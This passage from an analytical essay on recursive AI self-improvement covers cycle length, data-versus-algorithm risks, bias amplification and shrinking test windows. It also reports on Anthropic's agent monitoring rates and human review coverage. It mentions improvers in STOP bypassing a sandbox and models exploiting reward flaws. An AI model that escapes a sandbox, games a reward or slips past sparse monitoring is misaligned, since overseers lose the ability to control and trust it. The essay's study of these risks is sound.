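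In the note published by METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration a very loose first draft. They say none of the arguments for an early end to acceleration is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The 9% is therefore evidence that the loop was not far above the threshold, but weaker evidence that it was safely below it.

### How long each round takes

Even with a reproduction number above 1, the length of the development cycle limits how fast gains can compound. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a small advantage can be multiplied by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research goes on in between. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the advantage can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year if cycles last six months, or about fivefold if they last three.

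*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a related result for the most extreme case, where capability becomes infinite in finite time. This requires the time each loop takes to shrink rapidly towards zero. The paper also finds a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

A faster tuner can shorten a model's development cycle by at most the time spent on tuning. If tuning takes up 10% of a six-month cycle, a tuner that worked instantly would save about 18 days. Similarly, a faster search for kernels does little to shorten the months until the next Gemini model.

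### Improvement through data and through algorithms

An AI system can improve its successor by changing the training data or by changing the training algorithm, which includes the architecture, the hyperparameters and the optimiser. Quintin Pope, with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, argued in an essay from the time of GPT-4 that improvement through data is riskier. They call the view tentative and give three reasons for it:

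- Models get most of their behaviour from their data. Changes to algorithms have mostly been "value neutral". One architecture may be worse than another at learning from examples in a prompt, for instance, but it is unlikely to be more hostile to users.
- Language models were already good at sorting and rewriting data, but far below human level at AI research.
- New algorithms rarely break the methods that make models safer. A model with a replacement for attention could probably still learn from human feedback.

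They mainly worry that small tendencies could grow over generations of models. Suppose a model has a slight bias against some group of people and has to remove implausible texts from the next model's training data. It may remove too many favourable texts about that group, so the next model is more biased and removes even more. The same could happen to a writing style, or to the meanings of words, which would make it harder to control models through language.

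On this view, choosing a better learning rate is the safer kind of improvement, but a learned tuner that trains on its own searches also improves through data. If the first tuner tests high learning rates in 5% of its trials, and each successor, trained on its predecessor's records, tests them half as often, the fifth tuner would test them in about 0.3% of trials and could easily miss a problem where they work best.

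Mixing in older records might prevent this. Pope cites work at Meta in which a language model kept almost all its performance on earlier tasks when 1% of the old data stayed in the mix. Pope also warns that a system can build up a bias of its own if it repeatedly picks which old data to keep.

The second of the three reasons is now much weaker than it was. Language models do much of the research at Anthropic, so changes to algorithms need supervision too. STOP shows that such changes can be harmful, because some of its rewritten improvers bypassed a sandbox without any change to training data.

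Data and algorithms are also hard to separate. One of the essay's examples is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which made models' final answers more accurate but their written reasoning less accurate. The training method caused both changes, but it did so using text that the models had generated.

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists open problems with self-improvement through both data and code. Models that learn from their own output can exploit flaws in the reward or drift away from human reasoning. When models change their own code, the changes may be unsafe or incorrect, and people may not understand them. The paper doesn't rank these risks, and no experiment has compared them directly. The claim that data is riskier than code remains plausible for biases and values, but it is weaker for code that runs with access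 to real systems.

### Less time to test each model

Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden increases in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. If testing a model takes two months and a new one arrives every six, the testers have four months to spare. At one model every two months they have none, and at a faster pace each model would be out of date before its tests finished.

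Faster tuning alone would hardly cause this, since in the example with s = 0.1 it saves at most 18 of those 180 days. Automating programming, experiments and review could shorten the cycle much more. Better optimisers can also help the testers. For example, Google's researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes that read a model's internal activity.

How much they help depends partly on the resources that safety work gets. Mint reports that in one week in July, safety work got about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research, and about 12% of the computing for research that AI itself carried out.

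Human attention is scarce. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses things, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

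Weston and Foerster propose building AI that does research with people instead of replacing them, so that someone can steer each step. They expect this to be faster as well as safer, but their position paper reports no experiment that tests it. Anthropic's experience with code review counts against the claim about speed, because human review now holds up the rest of the work. The delay also gives reviewers a chance to find mistakes before they reach the next model.

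Ghaffary reports that Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its employees have. They could start testing while a model is still in development, which would recover some of the time lost to a shorter cycle.
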